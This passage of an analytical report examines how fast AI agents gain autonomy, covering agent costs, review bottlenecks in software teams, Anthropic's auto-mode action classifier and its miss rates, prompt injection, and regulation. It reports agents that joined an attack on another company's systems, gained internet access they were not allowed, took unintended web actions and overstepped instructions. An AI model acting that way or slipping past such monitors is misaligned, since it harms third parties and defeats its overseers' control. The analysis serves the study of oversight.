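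Lower prices also let a company retry when an agent fails, provided it can test whether the agent succeeded. In the half-life model, an agent with a 50% horizon of *h* needs 2^(*t* / *h*) attempts on average to complete a task of length *t*. If each attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge, the agent stays cheaper on tasks up to about five times its horizon, where it needs 32 attempts on average. Cutting the price tenfold extends that to about eight times the horizon. Improving reliability matters more, because doubling the horizon doubles the maximum length of task on which the agent is cheaper.

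Human review doesn't get cheaper nearly this fast. If the $20 run falls to $1.54 after a year and the review still costs $100, the review's share of the combined bill rises from 83% to over 98%. The calculation of whether review is worthwhile hasn't changed, but the reviewer's fee is now almost all that the company could still save.

### Whether the money could run out

Low prices could be temporary if AI companies sell below cost and investors cover the difference. Anthropic's accounts suggest that any subsidy is small. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Prices about 3% higher would have covered the loss if customers had bought the same amount.

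Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes.

The greater risk is Anthropic's spending commitments, which total $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments outside that total. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If the commitments fell due evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $68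 billion.

Another quarter of 47% growth, the latest rate, would raise revenue to $100 billion a year. But growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before, Nolan reports, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Anthropic can probably afford its commitments if demand keeps growing fast, but it would need a great deal of new money to pay for them if revenue stalled near its present level.

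Trouble at one AI company could also spread to other companies. A supplier that borrows to build data centres relies on AI companies to pay for them, and a chip maker that invests in an AI company can lose both its investment and a customer.

A funding collapse would first stop projects that still need money, such as new data centres and the larger training runs planned for them. Companies would probably also cut the computing power for experiments, which would slow the search for better algorithms. AI autonomy could then grow much more slowly for several years. This seems the most likely way for economics to hold it back before the end of 2031.

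But companies' existing models would still work, and their existing data centres would still be worth running. An H100 needs up to 1.7 kilowatts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs up to about 17 cents an hour. Even if the owner went bankrupt, a buyer could profit from renting out the chip for more than the cost of electricity, staff and maintenance. Because fewer training runs would need chips, running an agent might even become cheaper.

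Companies could therefore keep granting agents more autonomy through a crash, as they learned what they could safely hand to existing agents. Those short of money would have another reason to do so, because skipping a $100 review saves money today, while the failure that the reviewer would have caught may not happen until next year.

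## Checking whether human review becomes the bottleneck

A company that decides to pay for review still has to find people with time to do it. The length of task that agents can finish doubles every few months, but a reviewer's working hours stay the same. If a person has to review every piece of agent work, reviewers' time will eventually limit how fast the work gets done.

### How checking limits the gain from faster agents

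Amdahl's law shows how large this effect is. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl put it forward in 1967 to explain why extra processors help little when a program can only partly use them. Suppose checking takes a share *r* of the work and everything else becomes *k* times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of:

*S* = 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*)

A software project with 80 hours of writing and 20 hours of checking follows the same arithmetic as the 100-day research project discussed earlier. If agents do the writing ten times as fast, the whole project becomes 3.6 times as fast. Faster writing alone can never make it more than five times as fast, because the checking still takes 20 hours.

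The same formula shows why companies are tempted to check less. If agents are still ten times as fast but checking is halved to 10 hours, the project takes 18 hours, making it 5.6 times as fast as it was originally. That is a bigger gain than infinitely fast agents would bring with full review.

If a company in this position keeps reviewing everything as carefully as before, finished work piles up waiting for review, and the amount of agent work it can use grows only as fast as its review capacity. If it reviews a smaller share of the work, or reads less carefully, agents can keep taking on more, with less oversight. The bottleneck therefore affects how much autonomy companies grant agents and how closely they oversee them, but not how capable the agents are. Two large 2026 studies of programmers offer evidence on which option companies choose.

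### Output that waits

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and review each other's changes. It matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included many people who were using AI without leaving a public trace.

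Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions that other people can use). Agents that work alongside the developer had the most uneven effect, increasing lines of code by 741%, pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) by 65%, and releases by 20%.

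Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to human work in later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They fitted a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10%. Agents do better because they also help with some later stages, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow if AI takes over more of those stages. Demirer told MIT Sloan that companies should look for where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there.

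The study supports the view that people are the bottleneck on output, but it doesn't measure how long changes wait for review. A team that publishes once a month may put more into each release without publishing more often. A lack of demand may also explain some of the missing output. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps did not.

### Review that thins

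*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Staff had no spending limit on AI tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and attributed a rise of roughly 50% to the developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at the same time, so the researchers could not tell how much of it was due to AI.

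The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the number per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The table converts these percentages to counts for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
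|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. One would expect this if people can give only a fixed amount of careful attention and approve the remaining changes with a click.

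The company therefore mostly gave each change less review, although some changes were also delayed. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same developers.

The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, the human reviews that disappeared may not have been catching much, or the damage may not have shown up yet. He and colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects, as well as code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence about rare, serious mistakes.

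Other organisations have kept more of their human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few very active people account for it.

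The decline was much steeper among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators". People reviewed less than 30% of their pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024. These contributors already received less review than others before they had agents, so AI explains only part of the difference. But if more programmers start to work this way, the overall review rate will probably fall towards theirs.

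### Why companies tend to choose less review

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that thinner human review is the normal outcome. In their model, getting AI to do a task becomes cheaper as computing power grows, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience, and on how long it takes to find out whether the work was good. Checking therefore becomes the scarce input. Competition still pushes companies to use unchecked work, because they gain from the extra output while other people bear part of any damage it causes.

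Suppose the amount of agent work triples each year while reviewers' capacity grows by 10%. If reviewers can check all of this year's work, they can check 37% of next year's and 13% of the following year's. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to respond by checking samples and saving their experts for the riskiest cases.

Their paper is theoretical, and its pessimistic conclusion depends on checking continuing to take a lot of effort. They accept that checking sometimes takes far less effort than doing the work, as with a mathematical proof. Programmers can also make some work this easy to check by writing better tests. It is much harder to do this for a business strategy, because it may take years to find out whether the strategy has worked.

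The GitHub results only partly fit the theory, because most of the 224 organisations still reviewed most changes. Habit, or project rules that require a second person's approval, may have slowed the decline in review. The company that He and colleagues studied was also under unusual pressure, because its target was based on the number of pull requests, regardless of how carefully anyone had read them.

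### Why adding a person may not add oversight

Hiring more reviewers helps only if they notice mistakes. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks with an agent and approved or refused its commands. In each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time.

Approval fatigue led testers to approve more dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of those that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Even early on, they approved about five in six, so fatigue can't be the main reason they approved dangerous commands. Approving commands one at a time seems to be a poor use of human attention. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and had none of their own code to lose.

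Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, Claude Code's automatic approval setting, which blocked 89.0% of them. The testers caught six commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%.

Mitchell and colleagues trace the problem to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She observed that the more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about the system's current state. But they still have to take over in an emergency, when they need both the skill and the knowledge.

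Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents have the same effect on the people who supervise them. They cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward work that is easy to approve over work that is right.

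The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI help, which is weak evidence that experienced engineers become worse at finding bugs. Still, anyone who stops practising a difficult skill will probably lose some of it. Catalini and colleagues add that junior staff become experts by doing routine work, so automating that work reduces the supply of future reviewers. Because expertise takes years to build, most of this shortage would probably appear after 2031.

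Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the reviewer's job:

- The software asks reviewers to record their own judgement before it shows them the agent's recommendation.
- It groups related actions so that a person can judge a complete piece of work instead of dozens of separate commands.
- Managers plant known errors in the agent's output. If a reviewer misses them, that person takes a break, changes tasks or gets more training.
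- Reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and rotate between tasks.
- The reviewer is someone who gains nothing from approving the work.

Grouping actions could save time and improve attention, since Claude Code users reject far more plans than individual commands. Most of the other proposals would add time. If they raised the checking in the 100-hour project from 20 hours to 30, the project would take 38 hours with agents, and the overall speed-up would fall from 3.6 times to 2.6. Planted errors are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the results to judge staff. Better human review is possible, but it makes the bottleneck worse, so a company under pressure to produce more has a reason to avoid it.

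### Letting AI review AI

The third option is to hand the checking to another AI system, whose capacity can grow along with the agents'. Auto mode is the best-documented example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes how it decides whether each action can go ahead:

1. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file or searching text, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later.
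2. For most other actions, such as running a command or fetching a web page, a second model makes a quick yes-or-no decision. Its instructions tell it to block the action if in doubt.
3. If it decides to block, the model looks at the action again and reasons about it before making a final decision.
4. When it does block an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

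The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it with a plausible excuse. It judges whether an action could do serious harm and whether the user authorised it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up old files has not clearly agreed to let it delete the copies that colleagues share.

Anthropic has published several estimates of how many dangerous actions the system misses.

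| Test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions (March) | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders (March) | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the paid testers (August) | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic had improved the system (August) | 7% |

The real cases are the most relevant, but there are so few that the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff caused false alarms.

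Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This result agrees with the experiment's, but it is weaker evidence because users choose their own mode and another AI model graded the harm.

In March, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected to the system because a check based on an AI model can give different answers to similar cases. He preferred a sandbox, a closed environment with fixed rules about which files and websites an agent can reach. In August, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

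Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material that it reads. Anthropic reported that an outside company had tried 720 such attacks on its newest models in auto mode and that none succeeded. Willison asked for more independent confirmation, with good reason. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times, so as many as 4% of similar scenarios might still work, and an attacker who can keep inventing new ones needs only one to work. Willison proposes keeping agents away from any data or tools they could use to cause harm. This is anticipatory oversight, which doesn't depend on a human or AI noticing the attack.

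A better check can also increase total damage if it encourages people to run agents more. In Anthropic's experiment, people let through 86% of the dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%, about an eighth as many. If a company switched from manual approval to auto mode and then ran its agents eight times as much, roughly the same number of dangerous commands would get through. Agent running time at OpenAI rose elevenfold in 2026, so an increase of this size is realistic.

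Catalini and colleagues also warn that an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. Suppose an agent makes ten serious mistakes in 1,000 jobs and the reviewer misses 11% of them, so about one gets through. If the two models share a blind spot that covers half of those mistakes, five or six get through. The company's records look the same either way, because they show that the reviewer checked all 1,000 jobs. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer reduces this risk but can't remove it, particularly when both models are versions of Claude. Tests built from known failures will tend to underestimate the risk.

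### Less oversight or a different kind

If oversight means human minutes per hour of agent work, auto mode clearly reduces it. Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. But people still decide what the system should block, and a person still takes over after repeated blocks. For stopping dangerous commands, this looks like a different kind of oversight, and probably a better one than the inattentive clicking it replaces. It is worse for the minority of users who read every request. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review where mistakes could damage important systems.

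Auto mode also leaves the original bottleneck in place. It checks whether an action is safe and authorised, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the work in a pull request is correct and worth having. At Adobe, agents in auto mode build web pages and hand engineers finished pull requests to review. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, so removing the small approvals sends more work to reviewers.

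Replacing people with AI takes away the most oversight at that final review. A reviewer who reads the code also learns how the system works, and may notice that nobody needs the new feature. When an AI tool reads the code instead, the number of bugs may not increase, but fewer people understand the code well enough to step in later. The quality measures in He et al. would not show this loss.

Human review is therefore unlikely to stop agents from doing more work alone before the end of 2031, at least where companies can choose how much to review. Finished output will grow more slowly at companies that read everything, and competitors that read less will gain. In software, reading less already looks like the easier choice, because tests and AI reviewers can do much of the checking. Where results are harder to test, careful companies will have to let more work wait for review.

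## Checking the limits set by organisations, insurers and law

Regulators decide how much some organisations must review. Other organisations have set their own limits, or stopped work after something went wrong. People can lift any of these limits, so how long each lasts depends on who would have to agree and what evidence they would want. This question arose for airlines and driverless taxis before it did for AI agents, and the outcomes were very different.

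### Why airliners still have two pilots

Automation has already removed most of the crew from the cockpit. A long-haul airliner of the 1950s might have carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. By the 1980s, manufacturers were designing large jets for two pilots alone. The crew has not shrunk since, although the technology has kept improving. The aviation magazine FLYER describes an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself while its two pilots held their hands over the controls.

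Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a small further step, in which one pilot flies alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into whether this would be as safe as keeping two pilots on duty. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

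Most of the obstacles had little to do with steering the aircraft:

- In one simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become incapacitated. Sensors are less accurate, especially when a pilot is only partly impaired.
- A pilot who has just woken up may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, both pilots have as little as 15 seconds to put on oxygen masks.
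- The solo period would last up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go to the toilet every two hours or so.
- Nobody checks the decisions of a pilot who is alone. In one simulator session, a pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot had returned.

Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace the second pilot's cross-checks. Software can check predictable tasks, but the second pilot is also there for unpredictable ones.

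Airlines still use a second pilot because anyone who wants to remove one has to show that flying would stay at least as safe, and an autopilot that copes with nearly every flight doesn't meet that standard. Airlines would also save little. Rutten and colleagues expected the limits on pilots' working hours to stay the same, and airlines would have to pay for new systems and training. The cost comparison used earlier for agents also favours keeping the second pilot, because review costs little and an uncaught failure could kill everyone on board.

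The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, has also defended the rule. It argued in a paper for the UN's aviation agency that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members have jobs to protect, but the European study supports their argument.

This limit will almost certainly last beyond 2031. EASA has postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It also wants new cockpit technology to be proven on ordinary two-pilot flights first. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* quotes the agency as saying that fully single-pilot flights are "not foreseeable in the next decade".

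### How Waymo removed the driver and kept remote staff

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, removed the driver from its cars but kept remote staff, whom a car can contact when it can't interpret a situation. The staff answer its queries and suggest what to do, while the car keeps driving itself.

This kind of oversight survived because it is cheap. A driver costs an hour's wages for every hour a car is on the road. If one remote worker could look after 40 cars, the cost per car would fall by 97.5%, and each car would get at most 90 seconds of attention an hour. Removing those 90 seconds would save very little and leave nobody to help a car that got stuck.

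California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, showing how quickly a regulator can withdraw permission. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that several of the company's cars had entered a freeway construction closure, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

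Waymo's safety record did not prevent the ban. The company calculated that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But the state acted on a failure to obey a police roadblock, which a crash rate doesn't measure. The ban was also narrow, and a week later Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

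Airlines have to convince a regulator before they can remove a pilot. Waymo got permission to remove the driver, then lost permission to drive on freeways without one after mistakes that injured nobody. The freeway ban could end within months if Waymo fixes the problem and satisfies the state, whereas the two-pilot rule has lasted for decades.

Most office and programming agents face neither kind of control. A company needs no permit to let an agent edit its software or answer its email, so regulators have no permit to withdraw. The precedents are a better guide to agents that would prescribe drugs, operate a power grid or move other people's money, where licences and regulators already exist. Even there, a regulator can make exceptions. In January 2026, Utah and the company Doctronic began a trial in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

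### Whether institutions set the pace

Some researchers expect most of the economy to change only as fast as its institutions do, however good the technology gets. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products and adopting those products. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had rebuilt the production line around them.

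The essay argues that adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind invention. It also points out that counting users makes adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

In November 2026, with far better models available, the two still held the core of this view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of its effects on society to depend on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want researchers to find out which parts of drug testing could safely become faster.

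They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. This gives organisations such as hospitals a good reason to move slowly and wait for reliable evidence.

Software is the best counterexample to the claim that organisations will soon limit AI autonomy. Within one summer, agents at OpenAI's research organisation went from running for fewer hours than staff worked to running for about three times as many. Developers can add an agent by updating a program that staff already use, so nobody has to rebuild a factory, and they can make automatic approval the default, as Anthropic did with Claude Code.

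Both sides can be right, because one is concerned with AI's effects on society and the other with the autonomy granted to agents. The software evidence fits Kapoor and colleagues' view of the effects on society well, since AI tools have increased the code that developers write far more than the releases they publish. But granted autonomy rises as soon as people stop approving an agent's steps, even if the extra code never reaches a customer. Slow institutions can therefore delay the benefits of agents without delaying the loss of supervision.

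A lack of preparation doesn't seem to stop companies either. *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, while only one in five had a mature system for governing them. Tae Bolling runs an AI company and may have a commercial interest in the subject, and the companies surveyed may not carry out their plans. But if companies waited until their governance was ready, the two figures would be much closer.

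The two camps disagree less about high-stakes work. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) reports that both expected AI to remain unsuitable for settings that demand very high reliability until at least the end of 2029, unless strong artificial general intelligence arrived first. If that is right, institutions in those fields would have at most two years to change their rules before the end of 2031. That is far too short to change the rules for airliners, but a hospital that wanted agents to handle routine paperwork could change its rules in a few months.

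### Pauses after incidents

AI companies have also restrained themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents it was testing had taken part in an attack on another company's systems. It responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

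Despite the new safeguards, an agent under test gained internet access on 20 September that it was not supposed to have, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether. This second pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training resumed under tighter security and without internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

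The two pauses together lasted about 25 days. If all progress had stopped during that time, OpenAI would have lost about a quarter of a doubling at METR's latest pace, leaving its agents' time horizon about 15% shorter. The real loss was probably smaller, since other research continued. Even a company that paused for 25 days every quarter would only lengthen its doubling time from 3.6 months to about five.

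OpenAI also measured what happened when it restricted a single model. On 7 August, it moved Astra, then unreleased, into more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reported that over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That increase offset about 85% of the decline.

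These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads that OpenAI analysed. For every 100 units used initially, Astra-class models' use fell from 25.5 units to 10.4, while other models' use rose from 74.5 to 87.3, so the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that, under new restrictions, computing power will naturally shift to other uses.

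The finding suggests that a rule aimed only at the most dangerous model would mostly move research elsewhere. But it covers one week at one company, and computing power is not the same as progress, since work on a weaker model may teach researchers less. The broader shutdown in July did cause a sharp drop in reinforcement learning, so a restriction can reduce the total if it covers enough of the work. The restriction on Astra did not hold it back for long either, as OpenAI released it on 3 September, less than four weeks after imposing the new requirements, according to the dates in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

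Some of the new controls are permanent and have running costs. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. A company whose computing power triples each year increases it by 20% in two months.

Anthropic also restricted its testing. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That month it also decided to make automatic approval the default for many customers. The two decisions are compatible because models in development may not have finished their safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out about its own models. But the decisions show that a laboratory can restrict its own testing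 without reducing the autonomy that customers grant its models.

For now, the companies can lift these limits themselves. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025 version), an internal group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can accept or reject them. A board committee oversees the decision. Competition gives leaders a reason to keep any pause short. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work or releases, "but neither is stopping".

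Future pauses could be longer. The Next Web reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly set the pace of AI progress. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement-learning run is safe before they continue it. That would bring AI training closer to aviation, where the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to go ahead. Unlike in aviation, though, OpenAI would still judge its own evidence unless a law gave that job to someone else.

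### What the law requires now

The clearest legal duty of oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but it doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed earlier that year to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. At METR's latest pace, the time horizon of the best agents would grow about twentyfold during the first delay.

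Once it applies, providers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The amount of oversight must match the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

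Article 14 generally doesn't require anyone to approve each decision. A company could let an agent sort 10,000 job applications in a day, provided a trained person could follow what it was doing, overrule it and stop it. Article 14 therefore allows level 6 or 7 on the 1978 scale of automation, as well as level 5. The main exception is AI that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, much like the cross-check in a cockpit.

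The rule therefore preserves oversight in the uses it covers, but it leaves out most of the work described so far. An agent that repairs billing software, for example, is not normally a high-risk system. A law also cannot guarantee that the people overseeing a system pay attention. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment could refuse any command, but they still approved most of the dangerous ones.

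Only the EU's legislators can repeal the duty, so it is harder to remove than a company's policy. But they have already postponed its start once, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and they could do so again.

In the United States, the federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor may find that a company supervises its agents badly, but the commitments set no limit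 on how autonomous those agents can be.

Some binding rules exist. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the requirements its safety practices have to meet. These mainly concern how developers assess, manage and report serious risks, and don't specify how closely a customer should watch an agent.

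The United States and China have also endorsed human control of AI in very general terms. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement.

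These statements don't define control. A commander who approves every target has control, but a looser reading would also include one who can switch off a system that picks its own targets. Without a definition and a way to check compliance, the statements limit neither government. They matter more as a sign that both governments might accept a real agreement later.

### Bills that would block models or cap their growth

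Several proposals in the US Congress go much further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) describes a fourth, which would ban some systems outright. None had become law by early December 2026.

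| Proposal | Main sponsor | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | One Republican backer so far | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
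| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar | A ban on superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced AI development |

Requiring approval before release would limit what customers can use, but a company might still use an unreleased model for its own research. AI may already be speeding up that research, so models could keep becoming more capable of acting autonomously even if approval takes a long time.

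A cap on growth would address capable autonomy directly. Apart from an outright ban or pause, it is the only imposed limit here that could produce a real plateau. But it would start late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin, so if Congress passed it in July 2027, the cap could start in January 2029. By then, at METR's latest doubling time, the leading agents' horizon would be about 6,000 hours, or three work years. Even with a doubling time of seven months, it would be over 500 hours.

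Regulators would also have to decide what to measure. If they chose time horizons, the difficulties with that measure would lead to legal disputes, because a company could argue that its new model only looks better on a particular set of tasks. A cap on training compute is easier to check but would miss improvements in algorithms, which appear to account for much of the recent progress. A cap in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue, unless their governments agreed to similar limits.

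Congress is now more likely to pass a strong AI law. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that such a law had become much more likely, but it would still need President Trump's signature. A serious accident could change the politics within days, as mistakes on a freeway did for Waymo. A binding cap by 2031 is possible, but planning on one is risky because no law imposing it has passed yet.

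### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

Liability can lead companies to keep reviewers even when no law mentions oversight. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of jobs, and a review costs $100 and catches 80% of failures. If a failure costs the company $1,000, the review saves it only $16 per job on average, so the company skips it. But if each failure also does $20,000 of damage to other people and the company has to pay for it, the review saves the company $336 per job, so it keeps the review.

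Courts and legislators have been unwilling to let companies blame the software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The injured person must still prove the rest of the case, such as negligence.

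The EU's revised product liability directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective product has to pay for certain kinds of harm to individuals even if it was not careless. That gives developers a reason to build better safeguards, but the directive doesn't cover a business's lost profits, which an office agent's mistake is more likely to cause.

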